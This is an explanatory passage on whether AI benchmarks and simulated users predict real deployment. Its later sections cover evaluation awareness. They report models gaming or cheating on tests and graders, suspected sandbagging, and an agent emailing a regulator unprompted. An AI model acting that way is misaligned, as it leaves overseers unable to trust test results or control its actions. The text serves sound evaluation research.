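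2. It may also receive a persona. Each task in τ²-bench, a later version, gives the reason for the call, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and how to behave, for instance as "a mysterious person" who reveals little.
3. The simulator writes a message, the agent answers or uses a tool, and the two take turns until the conversation ends.
4. A program checks that the database has ended up in the one state the task defines as correct, and that the agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for.

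The simulated user in τ²-bench starts with far tidier information than most customers have. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that researchers had to rewrite the benchmark's instructions before giving them to people, because the originals prescribe emotions, supply every identifier and goal at the start, and reveal the intended solution.

The success check is also a simplified model, with its own faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, presumably because the right response to many of them is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged.

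### What simulated customers leave out

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. They then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so any difference in its success comes from the customer. The table compares the people with one widely used simulator, GPT-4o.

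| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts are approximate because they come from word lists and simple patterns, but the transcripts show why such differences might matter. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those, failed the identity check, tried again with a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was. The exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and refund method, and finished in three turns.

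The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people as customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in "easy mode". With four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, the agent did worse than with real people. This is probably because those models followed their role instructions poorly, which made the tasks harder but no more realistic.

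The simulator that writes most like a person may not be the best at predicting an agent's success. Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration error by grouping tasks by difficulty, taking the gap in each group between the agent's success with simulated and with human customers, and averaging the gaps. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for human-like style, while people compared with one another scored 87.4. Yet its calibration error was 9.6 points, the lowest among the 16 simulators in the main comparison, and two groups of people differed by 8.1 points. GPT-4o's unnatural politeness apparently did little harm to its predictions of the agent's success rate.

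Asking a simulator to be more realistic can also backfire. In an experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. The calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. One prompt on 50 tasks doesn't show that prompting can't work, but the result is a good reason to measure a simulator again after every attempt to improve it.

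The human customers also disagreed with the automated success check. They considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and undone or only partly done in 33% of those it had marked as successes. The customers aren't necessarily right, since they can't see the database and may be satisfied even when the agent has changed the wrong order. But a strict check can fail an agent that solved the problem in a way the task's designers hadn't thought of. A company that uses such a check needs to decide whether success in deployment means a correct database or a satisfied customer.

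### Errors that cancel in the average

An average success rate can look about right but be badly wrong for particular tasks and users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found this in *Lost in Simulation*, which used τ-bench's retail tasks, participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and GPT-4o as the only agent.

The first test changed only the simulator. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 9-point spread is larger than many of the differences buyers care about. If two vendors each test their own agent with a different simulated customer, one could lead by 5 points and still have the worse agent.

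For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and grouped the tasks by how many of the five runs succeeded. They chose three tasks from each of the six groups, which ranged from 0% to 100% success. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks, and the same program judged the results.

The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks is 50% by design. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, so the overall error was about 5 points. But the calibration error was 15.1 points, because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where the simulated success rate was 0%, and with 39.0% on tasks where it was 60%.

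The simulation can therefore overstate or understate the agent's success rate, depending on which tasks customers bring. Suppose a shop gets only these two kinds, and 80% are of the moderately hard kind. The simulation predicts 0.8 × 60, or 48%, while the real rate is 0.8 × 39.0 + 0.2 × 30.8, or about 37%. If 80% are of the hardest kind, the simulation predicts 12% and the real rate is about 32%. If a developer subtracted the average error of 5 points from every score, the first shop's score would still be too high, and the second's would be even further below the real rate.

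Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way the researchers sorted them. An agent with a 30% chance of succeeding at a task on each run has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the 0% group were easier than they looked. Fresh simulated runs of the same tasks would have removed this bias. Sorting is a less plausible explanation for the error in the 60% group. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so a task is more likely to have landed in that group through bad luck than through good luck. However, each group contains only three tasks, and another three might have given quite different gaps.

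#### Differences between groups of users

The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the White participants and 39.4% of the Black participants, a gap that remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The 50% success rate in simulation is therefore very close to the average for the White participants but more than 10 points too high for the Black participants. Success rates for the younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were 44% to 46%, not significantly different from those for young Americans.

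Adjusting the simulator made it match some groups better and others worse. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use fewer polite phrases, the calibration error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi worsened the match with Kenyans by 8.6 points.

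#### Who caused the failures

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. The customer was the main cause of 62% of the failures with people, usually through ambiguity, a misunderstanding or doing only part of the task. A developer who studies only simulated failures may therefore work mostly on the agent's execution and spend little time on helping customers explain what they want.

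This comparison may overstate the role of customers, though. The participants were following someone else's instructions, and people are more likely to misread a task sheet than their own wishes. They also had no parcel to return and no money at stake. People playing a role are also a simplified model of customers, though probably a better one than a language model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own study.

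Neither study shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, which matters most for choosing among systems, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the ranking of the *simulators* hardly changed, but no people talked to that agent.

### Checking a simulator against recorded behaviour

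A developer can also validate a simulator against existing records of what real users did, without recruiting anybody. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *TellOnce*. Their system, also called TellOnce, turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, so that somebody who has once asked the agent to delete its temporary files needn't ask again. To test it, they needed a simulated user who notices and objects when the agent breaks a preference.

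They took records from five AI researchers and picked out 357 moments at which the person had corrected the agent, along with 433 similar moments at which the person had let it continue. At each of these 790 points, the simulator had to decide whether to object and to what. The results, averaged over the five people, were:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of real corrections at which the simulator also objected | 0.953 |
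| Specificity | Share of other moments at which it stayed silent | 0.940 |
| Precision | Share of its objections that coincided with a real one | 0.864 |
| Rule recall | Share of real corrections at which it identified the person's actual preference | 0.668 |

For every 100 real corrections, the simulator objected at about 95 but made the right complaint at about 67. At the other 28 or so, it objected to something else. That may be good enough for testing whether an agent reacts to criticism at all, but it is a weaker basis for testing whether the agent learns what a particular person wants.

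The precision also depends on the share of corrections, which make up 45% of the moments in this test. Suppose that in ordinary work a user corrects the agent at 50 moments in 1,000. The simulator would object at about 48 of those and at 57 (6%) of the other 950, so fewer than half of its objections would match a real one. Precision in ordinary work may be higher than this, because the researchers chose the 433 moments without a correction to resemble the corrections, and most moments in ordinary work are probably easier to judge.

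The 790 points describe these five users fairly precisely but give little information about anyone else. Even if the simulator had worked well for all five and they were a random sample of users, it could still fail for up to 45% of the population, since a sample of five would miss a group that large about 5% of the time (0.55 to the power of five). AI researchers are also not a random sample. They know how such agents work and may correct them more explicitly than an accountant or a student would. Collecting more moments from the same people would not solve either problem, just as adding test items doesn't remove an automated judge's bias.

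A simulator that corrects agents too clearly could favour TellOnce over its competitors, because TellOnce depends on recognising explicit corrections. The main experiment used three invented user profiles, and the same model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the simulated corrections, interpreted them for TellOnce and its competitors, and judged whether the agents had followed them. On one benchmark, TellOnce reduced violations of the user's preferences by 19 to 42 percentage points compared with the best competing method. A lead that large would probably remain with real people even if the simulated user was moderately unrealistic. The smallest lead on the other benchmark was 3 points, which might disappear. Zhou, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated feedback can't capture the full variety of long-term work with people.

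### Medical advice

Fixed tests usually leave out the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford trial that measured how much this matters when members of the public use a language model to decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient ought to consider. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

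The trial, published in February 2026, shows how much results from testing a model alone can differ from results with users. Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. In every group that used a model, people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition. All three models date from 2024, so the trial can't show how people fare with current ones.

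The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models failed to mention a relevant condition in about a quarter to a third of the conversations, often because the user had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, people had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right, and 39% of the conditions that people finally listed were right, so users were barely able to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

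The trial also allows a comparison that the τ-bench studies don't, because people used three different models. The last column gives 95% intervals.

| | Alone: names a relevant condition | With users: mentions one in the conversation | Relevant conditions in the user's answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
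| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

The models rank differently in each column. Llama 3 is best alone, Command R+ mentions a relevant condition most often in conversation, and users of GPT-4o gave the best answers. Some of this variation is noise, since the percentages in the middle column are uncertain by about 6 points either way and the intervals for GPT-4o and Llama 3 overlap a lot. But Llama 3's lead when the models are tested alone is well outside sampling error, and it does not appear at all in users' answers. On this measure, a health service would have done best by offering no model, an option that a test of the models alone cannot evaluate.

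Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper ways of predicting these results. They first tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, chosen to cover the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of 60%, but their scores on the questions for a scenario were poor predictors of how well people did on it. In several cases, models scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had a language model play each participant. The simulated participants did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of people. Adding a conversation to the test was therefore not enough, because the simulated participants didn't reproduce real people's mistakes.

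### Laboratory work by novices

When testing for dangerous abilities, a developer would rather overestimate than underestimate what people can do with a model. Language models do well on written biology benchmarks, and researchers and policy experts worry that a model could help a beginner learn laboratory skills useful for making a pathogen. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with language models or with the internet only. The participants worked independently on five tasks that simulate how scientists rebuild a virus from its known genetic sequence. The investigators didn't know who was in which group, and they registered their analysis plan before they found out.

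In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The models had done well on written tests, but access to them did not visibly improve people's laboratory work. Besides knowing which step comes next, that work requires skilled handling, good timing and avoiding the small errors that ruin a culture, none of which a written test measures.

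But the result is much less certain than "no difference" suggests. The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. In relative terms, the data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. The whole sequence was so hard that almost everybody failed, which made any effect hard to detect. The study would have needed roughly four times as many people to reliably detect a doubling of the completion rate.

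The trial is therefore decent evidence that a model can score high on a written test without making most beginners competent, but poor evidence that a model adds no risk. It was the largest public trial of its kind, but it tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have come out. A developer who cites it in favour of releasing a newer model is assuming, without a test, that the newer model helps beginners no more than the old ones did.

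### Omissions that raise, lower or reorder scores

Simulated users and fixed tests produce scores that are too high when they leave out difficulties that real users create for the system. Simulated customers volunteer their details and stay patient, and a written medical scenario includes every symptom. Scores are also too high when a test leaves out the user's own decision, because a test of the model alone counts a correct suggestion as a success even if the patient would ignore it.

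Simulated users and fixed tests produce scores that are too low when they leave out help that people provide or solutions that people would accept. Some of the Oxford participants noticed a model's mistake and steered the conversation back. Similar corrections might explain why people did better than the simulation on the hardest retail tasks, although nobody has tested this. A success check that allows only one final state also lowers the score whenever another result would have served the customer just as well.

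Like any other discrepancy, these omissions change the order of two systems only if they affect them unequally, which happens when one system copes better with whatever is missing. Suppose a company is choosing between two assistants. Assistant D answers at once, while E asks for missing details before it answers, which annoys some customers who have already given them. Their success rates, in this invented example, depend on the customer's opening message:

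| | Complete opening | Incomplete opening |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant D | 90% | 50% |
| Assistant E | 85% | 75% |

If 90% of simulated customers begin with a complete description, D scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50, or 86%, and E scores 84%, so the company picks D. In the sample of 30 Oxford participants, 14 began with enough information. If real customers are like them, D succeeds 69% of the time and E 80%, a regret of 11 points.

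The company can avoid this mistake without knowing exactly what share of its customers start with a complete description. If that share is c, D succeeds in 50 + 40c per cent of cases and E in 75 + 10c per cent, so D is the better choice only if c is above 25/30, or about 83%. A hundred old support conversations would probably be enough to check whether it is.

Most real cases are not so simple, because people differ from simulators in many ways at once and nobody knows beforehand which differences matter. For these cases, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and reporting whether the ranking holds. The tests with people should include at least the two leading systems, because results for only one can't show whether their order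 is right.

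## Check whether the AI system behaves differently because it recognises a test

A test that reproduces the users and tasks of deployment well can still give misleading results if the system recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Capable models often recognise tests, but this affects the score only if it changes their behaviour. An evaluator therefore has to separate three questions: whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions this in its reasoning, and whether it acts differently as a result, which is the hardest to measure.

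### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones are tests. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, and sometimes the question itself suggested the answer. A model that answers correctly when asked may never have considered, while it was working, whether it was being tested.

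Other researchers look for unprompted remarks about testing, usually by having an automated judge read the model's chain of thought. This misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and prompted recognition as closer to an upper bound. The two measures can give very different results. In one study the paper cites, some models voiced suspicion in 17–21% of simulated audits. In another, models rated audits as less realistic than real transcripts 95% of the time.

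Researchers look for unvoiced awareness of a test in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A June 2026 review, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos behaved as if it knew about a test without leaving any trace in its chain of thought. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, but those models may have been aware without voicing it.

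None of these methods measures a change in behaviour. To measure one, an evaluator has to either compare the same model's behaviour in a test and in similar real cases, or change what the model believes about the test and see whether its decisions change.

Awareness also changes quickly between models, so a measurement on an old version is a poor guide to the new one. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) writes that awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the US level within a few months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

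### What gives a test away

Conventional tests are very easy to recognise. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues report that a detector labelled 98.9–100% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. The 5.38% are all false alarms, and the rate for replayed conversations was about the same, so the detector could hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones.

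AI systems can often recognise a test from its format alone. Few users type a question with four lettered answers and demand a single letter in reply. In Needham's study, the models' explanations cited formatting, synthetic web pages and the "flags" that some exercises contain, and the strongest models recognised particular benchmarks by name. For agents, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also lists inconsistent replies from tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem placed to provoke a reaction. The last is hard to avoid because a safety test usually has to contain a temptation or an obstacle.

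But a model's recognising nearly every test doesn't show that its scores are wrong. It may recognise a multiple-choice chemistry question as a test and still answer it exactly as it would answer a user. Evaluators can't isolate the effect of awareness by comparing failure rates on conventional tests with those in real use, because the tests are also harder than real use.

### Warnings in tests and in real coding work

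The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' decisions in a safety test with comparable decisions in production. The study concerns long tasks in which an agent has to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. OpenAI later relied on its result when it said that the test underestimates how often some models respect warnings.

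All six models did worse in the test. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points and says that the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it infers the test is for. Infobae reports a success rate of 46.1% over all test attempts, 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. This is plausible, because an agent on guard against hidden hostile instructions might mistake a genuine warning in a file for one and ignore it. The gap between test and production was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

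These comparisons alone can't establish the cause, because a confusingly worded warning might both make the model guess wrong and be harder to respect. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or a wrong one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

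The experiment is good evidence that a belief about the objective can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that awareness alone has no effect, because the models already voiced suspicion in most test cases, so the announcement added little information. It also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from beliefs about the objective, because the test cases only approximately match the real ones. If warnings in everyday coding are clearer or easier for the agent to obey, models would do better in production even if they couldn't recognise tests.

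OpenAI found across these six models that better test scores still tended to go with better behaviour in production. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and models from one developer are less independent than six unrelated ones.

A separate experiment also suggests that a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test is measuring. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined how the open-weight model Qwen3-32B responded to prompts from the FORTRESS safety dataset. The model complied more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. The difference was 24 to 46 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had altered the model's internal activations. A single figure for test awareness would therefore combine two beliefs that are associated with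 very different behaviour.

### Awareness can raise or lower a score

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave better. Hobbhahn reports that OpenAI's o3 took more covert harmful actions when researchers reduced this awareness and fewer when they increased it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

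A more recent example comes from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Adding one line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, had very different effects on two versions of Anthropic's model Fable:

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
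|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line announces the test and also reveals what it measures, so it is closer to Hsu and Arnesen's experiment with a named objective. The result therefore need not contradict their finding that announcing a test changes little. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Training can also produce a model that behaves worse when it expects to be graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed, automatically graded tasks. The trained model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tasks unrelated to grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader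 visible. A test with an obvious grader would exaggerate how dangerous this model is to an ordinary user, but it would correctly reveal a problem with using the model for graded work.

A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every safety score a little, because the direction of the correction depends on the model, the test and what the model takes the test to be about.

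### What this does to a decision

The gaps between test and real use in OpenAI's study are large enough to change whether a model meets a fixed limit. Suppose a developer requires an agent to respect 70% of warnings in real use, and a new model respects 46% in the test. If its gap lies within the range that Infobae reports, it respects between 56% and 83% of warnings in real use. The developer can't correct the test result by adding the average gap, because the gap differs between models by up to 27 points.

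A choice among systems goes wrong when the models differ in how often they misread the test. Take two invented agents, F and G, with success rates loosely based on the OpenAI figures:

| | Respects warnings when it reads the test correctly | When it suspects prompt injection | Share of test runs in which it suspects prompt injection | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 61% | 23% | 10% | 57% |
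| Agent G | 66% | 23% | 50% | 44.5% |

F leads by 12.5 points. But if neither agent makes this mistake in real work, G respects warnings more often, and choosing F has a regret of 5 points. The developer could separately report the runs in which the agent understood the objective, which would put G ahead, although those runs may also be easier. Naming the objective in the test is riskier because it removes the misunderstanding but also reveals what the evaluator hopes to see, so the score may be too high.

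The Fable figures show why this matters when approving a change. With the announcement, the new version cheats 46 points less than the old one. Without it, the difference is 23 points, so half of the apparent improvement depends on a sentence that no user would write. The new version looks better either way, but the honeypot may be recognisable even without the sentence. Fable 5.2 also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 had cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's wider set of honeypots.

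In tests of dangerous abilities, a model that does worse because it recognises the test looks safer than it is. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging. It did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, because the two organisations used different tests, which may measure different skills.

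### Making tests more realistic

If a model can't tell a test from real use, its beliefs about testing can't make it behave differently in the two. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making tests harder to tell from real use in Petri, where one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario for another. They measured realism by showing the tested model an audit and a real transcript and asking which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the audit 50% of the time.

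The first technique, critique refinement, spends extra computing power on each of the auditor's moves:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next move.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. This happens twice.
3. A copy of the tested model compares the results in pairs, and the auditor continues with the winner.

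The second technique runs the tested model inside the software that developers use, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the model sees the same system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders as in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12, and critique refinement on 149 scenarios of all kinds. The table shows how often the audit won before and after each change.

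| Tested model | Critique refinement, all scenarios | Real software, coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 1% → 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Critique refinement and running the real software each helped every model, and in coding scenarios the combination did better than either alone. But the improvement was small for the stronger models, and Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript 93% of the time after critique refinement. Running the real software makes the task's environment more realistic, but the auditor still invents the events. The results may slightly overstate the benefit of critique refinement, because copies of the same model helped write the audits and then judged them.

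Realism can conflict with the purpose of the test. As the auditor made its moves more realistic, it drifted away from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the specific goal in only 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved in the scenarios where the auditor kept to its task. Longer audits that used a similar amount of computing power uncovered more misbehaviour than critique refinement did, but they were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider longer audits better for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which they say rarely appear to game tests. They consider realism more important when an evaluator suspects that a model is gaming tests.

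More realistic audits also changed which models looked worrying. The score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and had nobody to turn to. The realistic audits seldom create that situation. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm that was part of routine work. These shifts could change a choice between models, but they don't measure evaluation awareness, because the realistic audits contain different events as well as fewer clues that they are tests.

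Other changes take less work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was, and that it disappeared when the researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking. Replaying real conversations avoids many clues that it is a test because users wrote the openings, although OpenAI warns that inconsistent simulated tools can still reveal that the environment is artificial. *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, so developers have to repeat the check for each release.

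*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two further approaches: keeping information about tests out of the training data, and directly suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Suppression is useful in experiments, but it alters the model, so the evaluator is no longer testing exactly the system users will get.

A test can be a bad stand-in for deployment even if no model recognises it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that believes it is really designing a company's security systems and behaves accordingly, but is later deployed in a different cybersecurity job. Its behaviour in the test doesn't predict what it will do in that job.

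### Awareness that developers may be missing

Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The company admits that it measures this awareness imperfectly, which could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. It now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It also intends to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models after deployment. Monitoring has the considerable advantage of covering real work, but it can suffer from the same problem, as Anthropic says models may also understand how they are monitored better than researchers think.

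Anthropic's published figures omit the quantity that matters most to a decision-maker, which is how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. For Anthropic's assessment, an investigator with access to the model's internal activations reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

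This comes closer to measuring behaviour than counting remarks in the chain of thought. But the judge infers the influence from one run and can't observe what the model would have done if it had believed the situation was real. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful and cases where it took fictional harm less seriously. Someone deciding whether to release Mythos 5.2 would need to adjust the measured rate of misbehaviour upwards for the first kind and downwards for the second, and the system card gives no basis for either adjustment.

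## Find out whether the best-scoring option is best only in the model

Developers usually compare several options, from ten prompts to several hundred settings, and take the one with the highest proxy score. An option can score highest because it is good or because an error in the test favours it, so choosing the highest score tends to select favourable errors along with good options. The error may come from chance in a limited number of test runs, which more runs would reduce. It may also come from a mechanism that the simplified model leaves out, or from an automated judge that treats two versions differently, and more runs would not correct either of these.

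### Luck at the top of the list

Suppose a company tests ten versions of an assistant on 400 tasks each, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. Each score then has a standard error of 2 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner's score is on average 1.54 × 2, or about 3.1 points, too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Each score is right on average, and the bias arises only because the company picks the highest one after seeing them all. The bias grows slowly with the number of options, from 1.7 points with three to 5 points with a hundred.

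The company loses nothing by choosing the winner here, since all ten versions are equally good. But it can be misled if it compares the winner's score with an independent standard, such as a fixed minimum. If the company requires a score of 82%, a single version with a true rate of 80% has a 16% chance of passing, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of ten such versions passes. The usual 95% interval doesn't prevent this. It should lie entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time, but for the winner of ten it does so about 22% of the time.

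Selection can inflate the score of even a single candidate if the company keeps a change only when it scores better than the current version. Suppose a change makes the assistant 2 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too favourable by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 3.1 points, according to a formula in Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

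Public leaderboards have the same problem with many more entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck adds to the top scores on 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, they had results for 173 systems. They drew a sample of 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranked the systems on it, and recorded how far the leader's score on that sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They averaged this excess over 5,000 such samples and multiplied the average by √(268/500), because a score from 500 tasks is less noisy than one from 268.

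Two systems shared the lead with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that to luck. That correction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The researchers put 13 systems in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the benchmark. Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, they ranked systems on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

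Ten equally good systems with independent errors would have produced an overstatement of 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, about three times the estimate. The estimate is probably lower in part because the systems tend to solve the same tasks, so an easy sample of tasks raises every score together and doesn't help one system overtake another. A correlation of 0.75 between the options' errors would halve the overstatement, since √(1 − 0.75) is 0.5. This is a good reason to give every option the same tasks.

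### Shrinking the winner's score

The standard correction is to move each score towards the average of the group:

corrected score = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (score − m)

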